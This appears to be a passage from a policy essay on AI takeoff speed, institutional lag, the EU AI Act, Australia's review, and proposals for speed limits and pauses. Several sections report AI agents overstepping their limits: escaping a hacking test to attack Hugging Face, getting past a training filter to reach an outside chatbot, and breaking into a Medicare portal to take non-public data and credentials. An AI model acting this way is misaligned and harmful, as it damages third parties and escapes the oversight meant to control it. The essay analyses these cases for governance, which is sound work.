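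The agents needed targets, but an economy that runs on connected computers has plenty of them even if few of its firms use AI. Caution about adopting AI would not protect other countries either, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a server in a country where hardly anyone has used a chatbot.

People inside AI companies might also become less likely to notice such behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, and open-source projects are only a rough guide to what happens inside a frontier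 developer.

### A security failure or a warning?

On the view that AI is a normal technology, the Hugging Face attack was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave some software a hacking task and more access than it realised, and the software attacked a target outside the test. Security engineers already know the remedies, such as stricter isolation and fewer permissions. The victim noticed within days, and OpenAI contained the agents and paused some of its training. Investigators then published their findings, so other developers could look for the same weaknesses. Companies learned to defend themselves against early internet worms in much the same way.

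This is a good account of what happened afterwards, and it fits the modest scale of the harm, but it is less convincing about the agents. Early worms did what they were programmed to do, whereas nobody had told hundreds of OpenAI's agents to organise themselves. It's also worrying that the victim announced the attack four days before the developer identified its source. And defenders can learn from failures only if they survive them, which they did in this case but might not with more capable agents.

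Later events could favour either reading. If stricter isolation keeps working as models improve, the attack will look like a mistake that the industry made once and corrected. It will also look that way if agents overstep only in hacking tests, where they are told to attack something. The case for an early loss of control would be stronger if agents got past barriers that had held earlier models, broke rules during work unrelated to hacking, or hid their actions from the people monitoring them. It would be stronger still if this happened at several companies with good security.

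The evidence so far is mixed. In September, two months after the attack, another OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. A barrier had failed again, even though OpenAI had every reason to be careful. But this time OpenAI itself stopped the training run, and the agent had done far less damage.

Successful escapes are only part of the evidence, because a developer with better barriers would have fewer of them even if its agents tried just as often. If companies published how often agents attempt to get past their limits, outsiders could tell whether a drop in escapes comes from newer models trying less often or only from better barriers.

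## How fast governments and other institutions respond

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took almost two months to notice and another four weeks to tell the government. The government accepted a list of reforms in November and plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

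These delays occurred at different stages of institutional lag. Detection lasts until someone with the power to act learns of a new capability or harm. Decision lasts until that person or body chooses a response, and implementation lasts until the response starts to change what people do. Correction is the time it takes to find out that the response works badly and fix it. Speeding up one stage may do little to shorten the others. A parliament that could pass a law in a day would still have done nothing about the Medicare breach in July, because nobody in Australia knew about it.

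### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model, not meant for release, to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published figures, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The model first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then hacked into the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records.

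OpenAI discovered the breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. Its security team had written up the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to collect security tips from the public. The email came 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

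The agency's staff checked this inbox once a day, partly because it attracts hoaxes, and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The agency took less than six days to respond, while OpenAI accounted for more than nine-tenths of the time the portal stayed open after the breach. But the government's own systems also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

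Even after the agency knew, other parts of government were slow to hear about the incident. Staff rated it low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on the same day, after a minister's adviser texted the agency to ask whether anyone had contacted it. Some of the early information was also wrong. OpenAI's email said the company had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the fuller text that IT-Online reports lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

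Albanese called the breach minor, so Australia could get by with a slow response this time. But Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, an attacker could find and exploit a flaw before anyone checks the inbox again.

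Australia decided fairly quickly. Albanese announced the breach in late September and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November. He promised a new safety regulator, and Head Topics reported that Australia would introduce mandatory safety standards. The review itself is more tentative. Its recommendation on incidents, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Almost five months after the breach, Australia had decided what kind of rules it wanted, but developers did not yet have to follow any of them.

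### Knowing too little, then acting too late

Governments would often act late even if they received every report immediately. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects usually become clear only as people deploy it widely and build it into economic and social life.

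A hospital could easily drop an AI scheduling system in the first month of use, but nobody would know yet which patients the system tends to push to the back of the queue. Five years later the pattern might be obvious from the records, but by then the clerks who used to do the scheduling would have left, and other software would depend on the system.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant drew attention to the pacing problem, in which technology develops faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, regulators struggle to update their rules and courts take years to decide a case. This leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under none.

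The pacing problem arises because regulators have to get through their own procedures, which would take time even if they knew everything about a technology. In the Collingridge dilemma, regulators don't know which rule to pass, so being able to pass one overnight wouldn't solve it. Simpler procedures would help with the pacing problem, but they might only lead a government facing the Collingridge dilemma to make mistakes sooner. That government needs earlier evidence, or rules that are easy to undo.

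Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse, and he wanted society to keep several options open so that it never depends on a single technology. As Genus and Stirling explain, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. By that standard, a tax office is well placed if it can switch between AI suppliers and its staff can still do the work themselves. An industry in which a few companies train the leading models in enormous data centres is much closer to what he warned against.

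His dilemma fits the Medicare breach less well, because it assumes that a technology is fairly harmless at first. The agent did its damage before anyone outside OpenAI had used the model. Favoring decisions that can be changed later also doesn't protect against irreversible harm.

### Years for laws, days for companies

The table shows how long some responses to AI have taken. The periods shown for the two American state laws begin only after legislators had agreed on a text, which makes those laws look faster than the European ones.

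| Response | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
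| EU amendments to the AI Act | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passage by the legislature, June 2025 | In force, January 2027 | About a year and a half |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | First audits, 2028 | At least 17 months |
| Australia's review | Medicare breach, June 2026 | Recommendations accepted, November 2026 | Almost 5 months |
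| First interim update of the International AI Safety Report | First report, January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in some training | Company links its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July 2026 | Announcement, 18 August 2026 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's wider pause | Agent gets past a filter, 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | 5 days |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), and developers of the most advanced models had to comply with it from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

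The five years in the table somewhat overstate the wait, because the European Commission's AI Office spent the final year in technical talks with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice (European Commission, 2026). Since August 2026 the office has also been able to demand access to a model for testing, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or ask it to take a model off the market. Taking a model off the market would have made no difference in the Medicare case, because OpenAI had never sold the agent involved. The AI Office now also has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This might help with such cases, because the office may not always have to wait for the company to report a problem.

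Implementation also depends on staff. The AI Office has 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, but funding for them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models until it has more resources.

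The EU amended its AI Act in eight months, although the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had predicted in *The closing window for AI governance* that the Act would be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators had good reason to hurry, because the duties for many high-risk systems would otherwise have started on 2 August.

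The EU's quick amendments to its AI Act delayed some of the Act's requirements. Systems used in fields such as education and employment now have until December 2027 to comply (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The deadline for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The Commission had tied its proposed delay to the technical standards that companies need to comply, which weren't ready. But the same amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026, so legislators can evidently tighten a rule within about a year when they agree on the harm.

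Companies can act much faster because a few managers can make the decision. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced its wider pause within five days of the September incident in which an agent got past a filter. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, in which case OpenAI took months. Even if OpenAI acted quickly to protect its own systems, it took four weeks to email a warning to somebody else in the Medicare case. Managers can also end a pause as quickly as they can order it, sometimes within a day, which is much harder to do with a law.

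The team behind the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence for policymakers and is backed by 30 countries, started publishing shorter updates between the yearly editions without any change in the law. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report had become too slow. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 per cent in the nine months after the exam appeared. The updates help governments learn of such changes sooner, but governments still have to decide what to do with the information.

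### What a fixed lag costs

Suppose a regulator writes a rule for the AI systems it can see today, and the rule takes effect after a lag of $L$ months. If some measure of capability $C$ doubles every $d$ months, the systems that meet the rule will exceed those it was written for by a factor of

$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)} = 2^{L/d}.$$

Suppose the lag is 24 months and progress is measured by time horizons. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run, which would make them about 11 times longer by the end of the lag. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which would make them 64 times longer. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. A rule that a regulator wrote for two-hour tasks would then apply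 to systems that can do tasks of about 22 hours at the slower pace, or 128 hours at the faster one.

| Lag | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

Halving the lag reduces the factor to its square root. At the faster pace, a regulator who cut the lag from 24 months to 12 would face systems eight times as capable as expected instead of 64 times.

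The formula also shows how quickly information goes out of date. In *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech*, published in the Hindustan Times, the astronomer Martin Rees and two other scientists propose that heads of government be briefed on technology regularly, for example every month, by advisers as senior as their national security advisers. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by about 19 per cent between monthly briefings and eightfold between annual ones.

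The formula doesn't depend on the date, so with steady exponential growth, a regulator whose lag stays at 24 months will face the same factor in 2036 as in 2026. The gap in hours will keep widening, but the rules will stay the same number of doublings out of date, and officials could learn to allow for that.

If progress accelerates, regulators can't rely on a constant allowance for growth that occurs before they respond. Suppose a regulator always takes one year to respond, while the doubling time falls from eight months in the first year to six, four and three months in the next three. Growth during the lag would rise from a factor of 2.8 to 4, then to 8 and 16. To keep the factor at 4, the regulator would have to respond within eight months in the third year and six in the fourth. A legislature that meets for a few months each year would find this very difficult.

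Suppose officials decide they need a rule in force before AI systems can complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. With a 24-month lag, they would have to start when systems could complete tasks that take a person just under four hours, if that time horizon doubles every seven months, or about 38 minutes, if it doubles every four. Faster growth means officials have to judge the danger from weaker systems, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

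### What the factors leave out

A system with 64 times the time horizon isn't 64 times as dangerous. Suppose a cyberattack takes a skilled person 30 hours. Raising the horizon 60-fold, from one minute to one hour, leaves the attack well out of reach, while only doubling it from 20 hours to 40 could bring the attack within reach. Danger also depends on defences. The Medicare agent succeeded because a public website had a flaw that let it run commands, and a more capable agent might have failed against a better-protected site. The factors measure how outdated a regulator's picture of the technology could be, but somebody still has to work out what that means for each kind of harm.

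Some rules also go out of date faster than others. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it, and a threshold like this can go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of the progress in 2025 came from better training methods that didn't need larger training runs, so a model below the threshold might be able to do what once required a model above it. The Commission can change the number without a new law once it recognizes that the number is out of date.

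Rules about duties or outcomes depend less on the technology of a particular year. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties that Australia is considering for AI companies. They would have to keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents promptly, allow independent assessments, publish their safety frameworks and respond when standards change. If the duty to report had existed in June, it would have applied to the Medicare agent regardless of its time horizon. The government is also considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable measures to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

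This is a strong objection to the idea that every law is obsolete before it takes effect. But some of the delay just comes later, when officials or courts have to decide what words such as "promptly" and "reasonable" require. Australia hasn't yet said how many days a company would have to report an incident. The EU's high-risk rules also consist largely of duties, yet the EU postponed them while it waited for technical standards. A penalty for a bad outcome comes after the harm, and it can make a company more careful beforehand only if the company expects to survive the accident and pay.

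### Emergencies

Governments can act much faster in a crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and on 3 October President George W. Bush signed a law allowing the US Treasury to spend up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the signing it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed. The decision, its implementation and this major correction took about six weeks in total.

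To act this fast, Congress gave officials wide discretion and attached few conditions to how banks used the money, which left many voters angry for years. The emergency sped up lasting regulation much less. Congress passed its main banking reform in July 2010, and regulators didn't finish the Volcker rule, which limits how banks may trade on their own account, until December 2013.

In March 2020, within weeks of the first Covid-19 lockdowns, the US Congress created a loan programme for small businesses. Officials knowingly relaxed their checks on applicants, because many honest businesses would have failed while waiting for careful ones. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, estimated that at least 17 per cent of the money in the agency's main pandemic programmes might have gone to fraudulent applicants. The agency disputed this and gave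 a much lower figure.

An AI emergency might similarly persuade a parliament to act within weeks. But an emergency speeds up only the stages after somebody has recognised it. Lehman's bankruptcy was obvious, while Services Australia first classified the Medicare breach as low impact. The Treasury could also rely on bank supervisors who had been collecting data for decades and on a central bank that could lend at once. A government that passed an emergency AI law tomorrow would have far fewer people able to carry it out. The United States could afford the money it lost to fraud, but emergency powers over AI might be hard to take back.

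### Governments that use AI

AI could also make institutions faster. The Centre for Future Generations suggests using it to detect threats automatically. An AI system could have read the email in Services Australia's inbox within seconds. It could also search a portal's code for flaws before an agent found them, draft a regulation, summarise thousands of consultation responses, or check whether a company's safety report contains what the law requires.

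How much AI would help institutions keep pace depends on which parts of the lag it shortens. Suppose a 24-month lag consists of six months of detection, eight of decision, eight of implementation and two of correction. Suppose also that AI cuts detection to one month, implementation to four and correction to one, while decision still takes eight because members of parliament have to hear from the public, argue and vote. The total falls to 14 months. If capabilities double every four months, they would grow about 11-fold during the shorter lag, compared with 64-fold during the original one. Even if AI made every other stage instant, capabilities would still grow fourfold during the eight months of decision.

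That is a large improvement, but the same tools may speed up AI development. If the doubling time fell from four months to two and a third months, the regulator would be back at a factor of 64 despite cutting ten months from the lag. AI companies also get new systems before governments do.

Faster tools would also create new work. Services Australia already receives hoaxes in its inbox, and anyone with a chatbot can now write a convincing one in a minute. Companies and lobbyists could send a regulator thousands of detailed comments that it has to answer. The regulator might then need AI to keep up with its correspondence, and would probably have to buy it from a company it regulates.

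## What to do while takeoff speed is uncertain

Governments have to decide how to regulate frontier developers before anyone knows whether AI research will keep speeding itself up. If takeoff is slow, strict rules will have brought little benefit while holding back useful products and shielding large companies from competition. If takeoff is fast, a government that waited may have no time to write any rules.

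A simple calculation compares the two mistakes. Suppose a set of rules would cost society $c$ in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, it would avert a loss of $b$, after subtracting the rules' own cost. If $p$ is the probability of a fast takeoff, the rules are worth having when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If $b$ is 20 and $c$ is 1, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. On those numbers, an official who was 90 per cent sure of a slow takeoff should still support the rules.

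These numbers are only for illustration, and others give very different answers:

| Case | $c$ | $b$ | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules that work | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The same rules, with a one in four chance of working | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Strict rules that work but do more damage in a slow takeoff | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Strict rules with both problems | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| A reporting requirement that helps a little | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |

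Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates of AI catastrophe and would call $p$ a guess. They also think restrictive rules can reduce resilience. If only a few companies may use the best models, hospitals and software makers can't use them to find their own weaknesses, and everyone is less prepared when the technology spreads anyway. In the calculation, this loss of preparedness raises $c$ and lowers $b$.

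Governments still have to choose despite the first objection, because a government that passes no rules is acting as if $p$ were below the break-even point. But the objection matters much more for some rules than for others. An official only has to think the chance of a fast takeoff is above 2 per cent to support the reporting requirement in the table. Before supporting strict rules that might backfire, she would need to know whether the chance is closer to 10 per cent or 60, and forecasters keep changing their estimates.

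### Where the two camps agree

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025.

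Much of the article depends on the idea of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful, which partly answers the complaint that nothing could refute it.

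Both camps also agree on many policies. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models during and after training. Governments should protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. Both camps think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, so they want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

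Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks automated research could produce strong AGI, more likely than not within ten years.

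The camps also disagree about whether people could control such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment helps but that other safeguards can provide much of the control. The *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This affects policy because a government that trusts the safeguards can allow a more capable system to run before anyone has solved alignment.

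A year later, some of Asterisk's shared predictions look too cautious. Both camps thought models might outscore experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions, up from about 0.5 per cent for the best model in March.

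Both camps also expected that automating part of AI research would speed up the research as a whole, "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled casts doubt on this, because AI was still mostly assisting people there and Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling as dramatic.

They wrote that by early 2029 the world would probably look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The first prediction is holding up, since about a quarter of American firms use AI at all. The second is less secure because the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on Noahpinion, says a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. But a proof needs no laboratory, and someone had already posed the question, so the prediction could still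 hold for most of science.

### Rules that take effect when AI accelerates

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what developments would alarm them, and write a rule that takes effect only if those developments occur. The rule must specify a measure of acceleration, a threshold, who judges whether a company has crossed it, and what must happen next. This can make $c$ much smaller, because the expensive measures never start if takeoff is slow. But if the rule takes effect too late, $b$ shrinks too.

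Anthropic has a trigger of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways for the company to meet its threshold for automated research. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make two years' progress in one, which has three conditions:

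1. Capabilities must improve at twice the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
2. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
3. It must seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

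Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects the doubling, so it doesn't have to wait for a full year's results.

By the time the pace of overall progress has doubled, researchers' productivity may have risen much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, makes a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so she reasons that algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, labour must have become four to nine times as productive to achieve this. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten times. If her estimate is right, a doubling of overall progress would not be an early warning, because Anthropic's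 researchers would already be about ten times as productive.

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction, partly because its best tests had become too easy, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining it.

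METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, although Zinner points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish METR's figure of 1.97 from the threshold of 2, so whether the models had crossed it was largely a matter of judgement.

That judgement changed within weeks. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment came out on the 5th, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On the 10th Anthropic told investors that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

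Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical AI development and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic alignment tests. These steps could make a stolen or misaligned model less likely, but none of them slows development. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A large enough fall in share prices stops trading whatever the exchange's managers would prefer, whereas Anthropic, when it met its threshold, said it was "evaluating the implications".

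### When the developer holds the evidence

In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it because companies that sell shares have to tell investors about risks. A developer that stayed private might not have disclosed it.

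Outsiders can't check the decision either, because it relies on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published assessment. Anthropic also had incentives in both directions. Crossing the threshold brings extra work and scrutiny, which is a reason to deny having crossed it, but a company about to sell shares may want investors to know how fast it is moving. A regulator therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that the company always understates its progress.

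An honest developer could also be wrong. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

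In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor conversations over eleven months. According to rud.is, Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. A company that can miss this kind of failure can also miss a gradual change in its own pace.

Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring every frontier developer to report the same measures and by giving outside evaluators a legal right of access. Regulators could receive the full evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do. The public would know that an official had checked it, and competitors wouldn't see it, which would deal with McCandlish's worry about showing other companies how to go faster. A stricter rule would treat the threshold as crossed whenever a developer withheld the evidence. That would cause some false alarms but give companies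 a strong reason to cooperate.

The threshold should also allow for the time it takes to confirm that a company has crossed it. If progress doubles in speed and evaluators need six months to confirm it, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. A regulator who wants to act when progress is twice as fast might therefore need to start preparing when it is 1.5 times as fast.

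### Slowing development on purpose

Other proposals would change takeoff speed itself. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" argued for this in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in an essay with a similar title. He asked companies to give evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with the industry on setting the pace. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

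In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes a law for frontier developers that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace of progress.

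Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains how the speed limit would work. A developer that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, a series that would be over within 24 months without a wait. If each doubling needs a new model, and the developer has to wait three months after each one before starting work on the next, capability would have doubled only three times by month 30, an eightfold increase. With a two-week wait, it would have doubled more than a dozen times, an increase of over 8,000-fold.

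If every doubling took 12 months, a three-month wait would lengthen each one to only 15. The rule therefore slows steady progress relatively little but has a large effect when progress accelerates, so it suits a government that doesn't know which to expect. In practice the wait would be less effective, because a developer could keep working with its older models. The developer might also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable".

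Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He doesn't think voluntary action is enough, because a single company that refused to take part could endanger the public.

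Amodei's fifth principle is less developed. It would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for the thresholds. A law that bound every frontier developer would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the details deserve close examination. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day the essay appeared, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Investors don't seem to have expected the delays to cost the company much, though share prices move for many reasons.

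### A pause agreed in advance

An unfinished proposal from Forethought would have the United States commit now to a one-month pause that begins when an intelligence explosion seems close. A panel of experts would decide when to start it, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the pause, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, the protection of democracy and property in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

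One advantage is that gradual acceleration would gain a clear starting point, which politicians find easier to respond to. Delegates would also know more than anyone does today and could use better AI to help them think. A one-month pause would do the United States little harm if it led its rivals by more than a month, though Forethought admits that the harm might be too great if the lead were smaller.

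The plan works best in a takeoff that lasts months or a few years. If takeoff lasted decades, ordinary politics could handle the same questions. If it lasted weeks, it might be nearly over before the delegates arrived. Forethought replies that governments could agree on everything beforehand and start the pause as soon as the panel announced its decision. They would need to agree beforehand, since even the EU's hurried amendments to its AI Act took eight months. In a month, diplomats could settle the last few disputes in a treaty they had already drafted, but they could not write one.

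A commenter on the proposal raised the more serious problem that everyone might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers building up in the meantime. In the gradual scenarios that Christiano and Kulveit's group describe, a panel watching for sudden acceleration might never find a reason to call the convention.

### What a few extra years would buy

Smith doubts that slowing AI development is worth the effort. He argues on Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion begins at some level of capability, AI will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He accepts that a slowdown might help alignment research keep up if progress were steady, but thinks an explosion would immediately outpace that research.

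Two to five years is about as long as a legislature needs to put rules in place, though it may be small compared with the future of humanity. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after passage, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took a little over five years. In the earlier example, where each nine-month attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working, two extra years allow two more attempts, with a 49 per cent chance that both fail. Five extra years allow six, with about a 12 per cent chance that all of them fail.

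This reply assumes that governments would use the time. If they spent it waiting for clearer evidence, Smith would be right that they had only postponed the problem.

Smith's objection is also weaker against some proposals than others. He imagines a slowdown that delays the start of the explosion but doesn't slow it afterward. Amodei's waiting period would still apply after the acceleration began, when each month matters most. Smith could reply with an argument he quotes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought automation gave such a large competitive advantage that if one country forbade it, another would go ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that a speed limit in a single country would work for long. The argument is weaker if other developers are far behind, which is partly why Amodei wants to keep the export controls.

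### Regulating self-improvement instead of computing power

Many rules for frontier AI identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends this approach, arguing that training compute corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained on DNA or RNA data, the threshold was $10^{23}$, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*.

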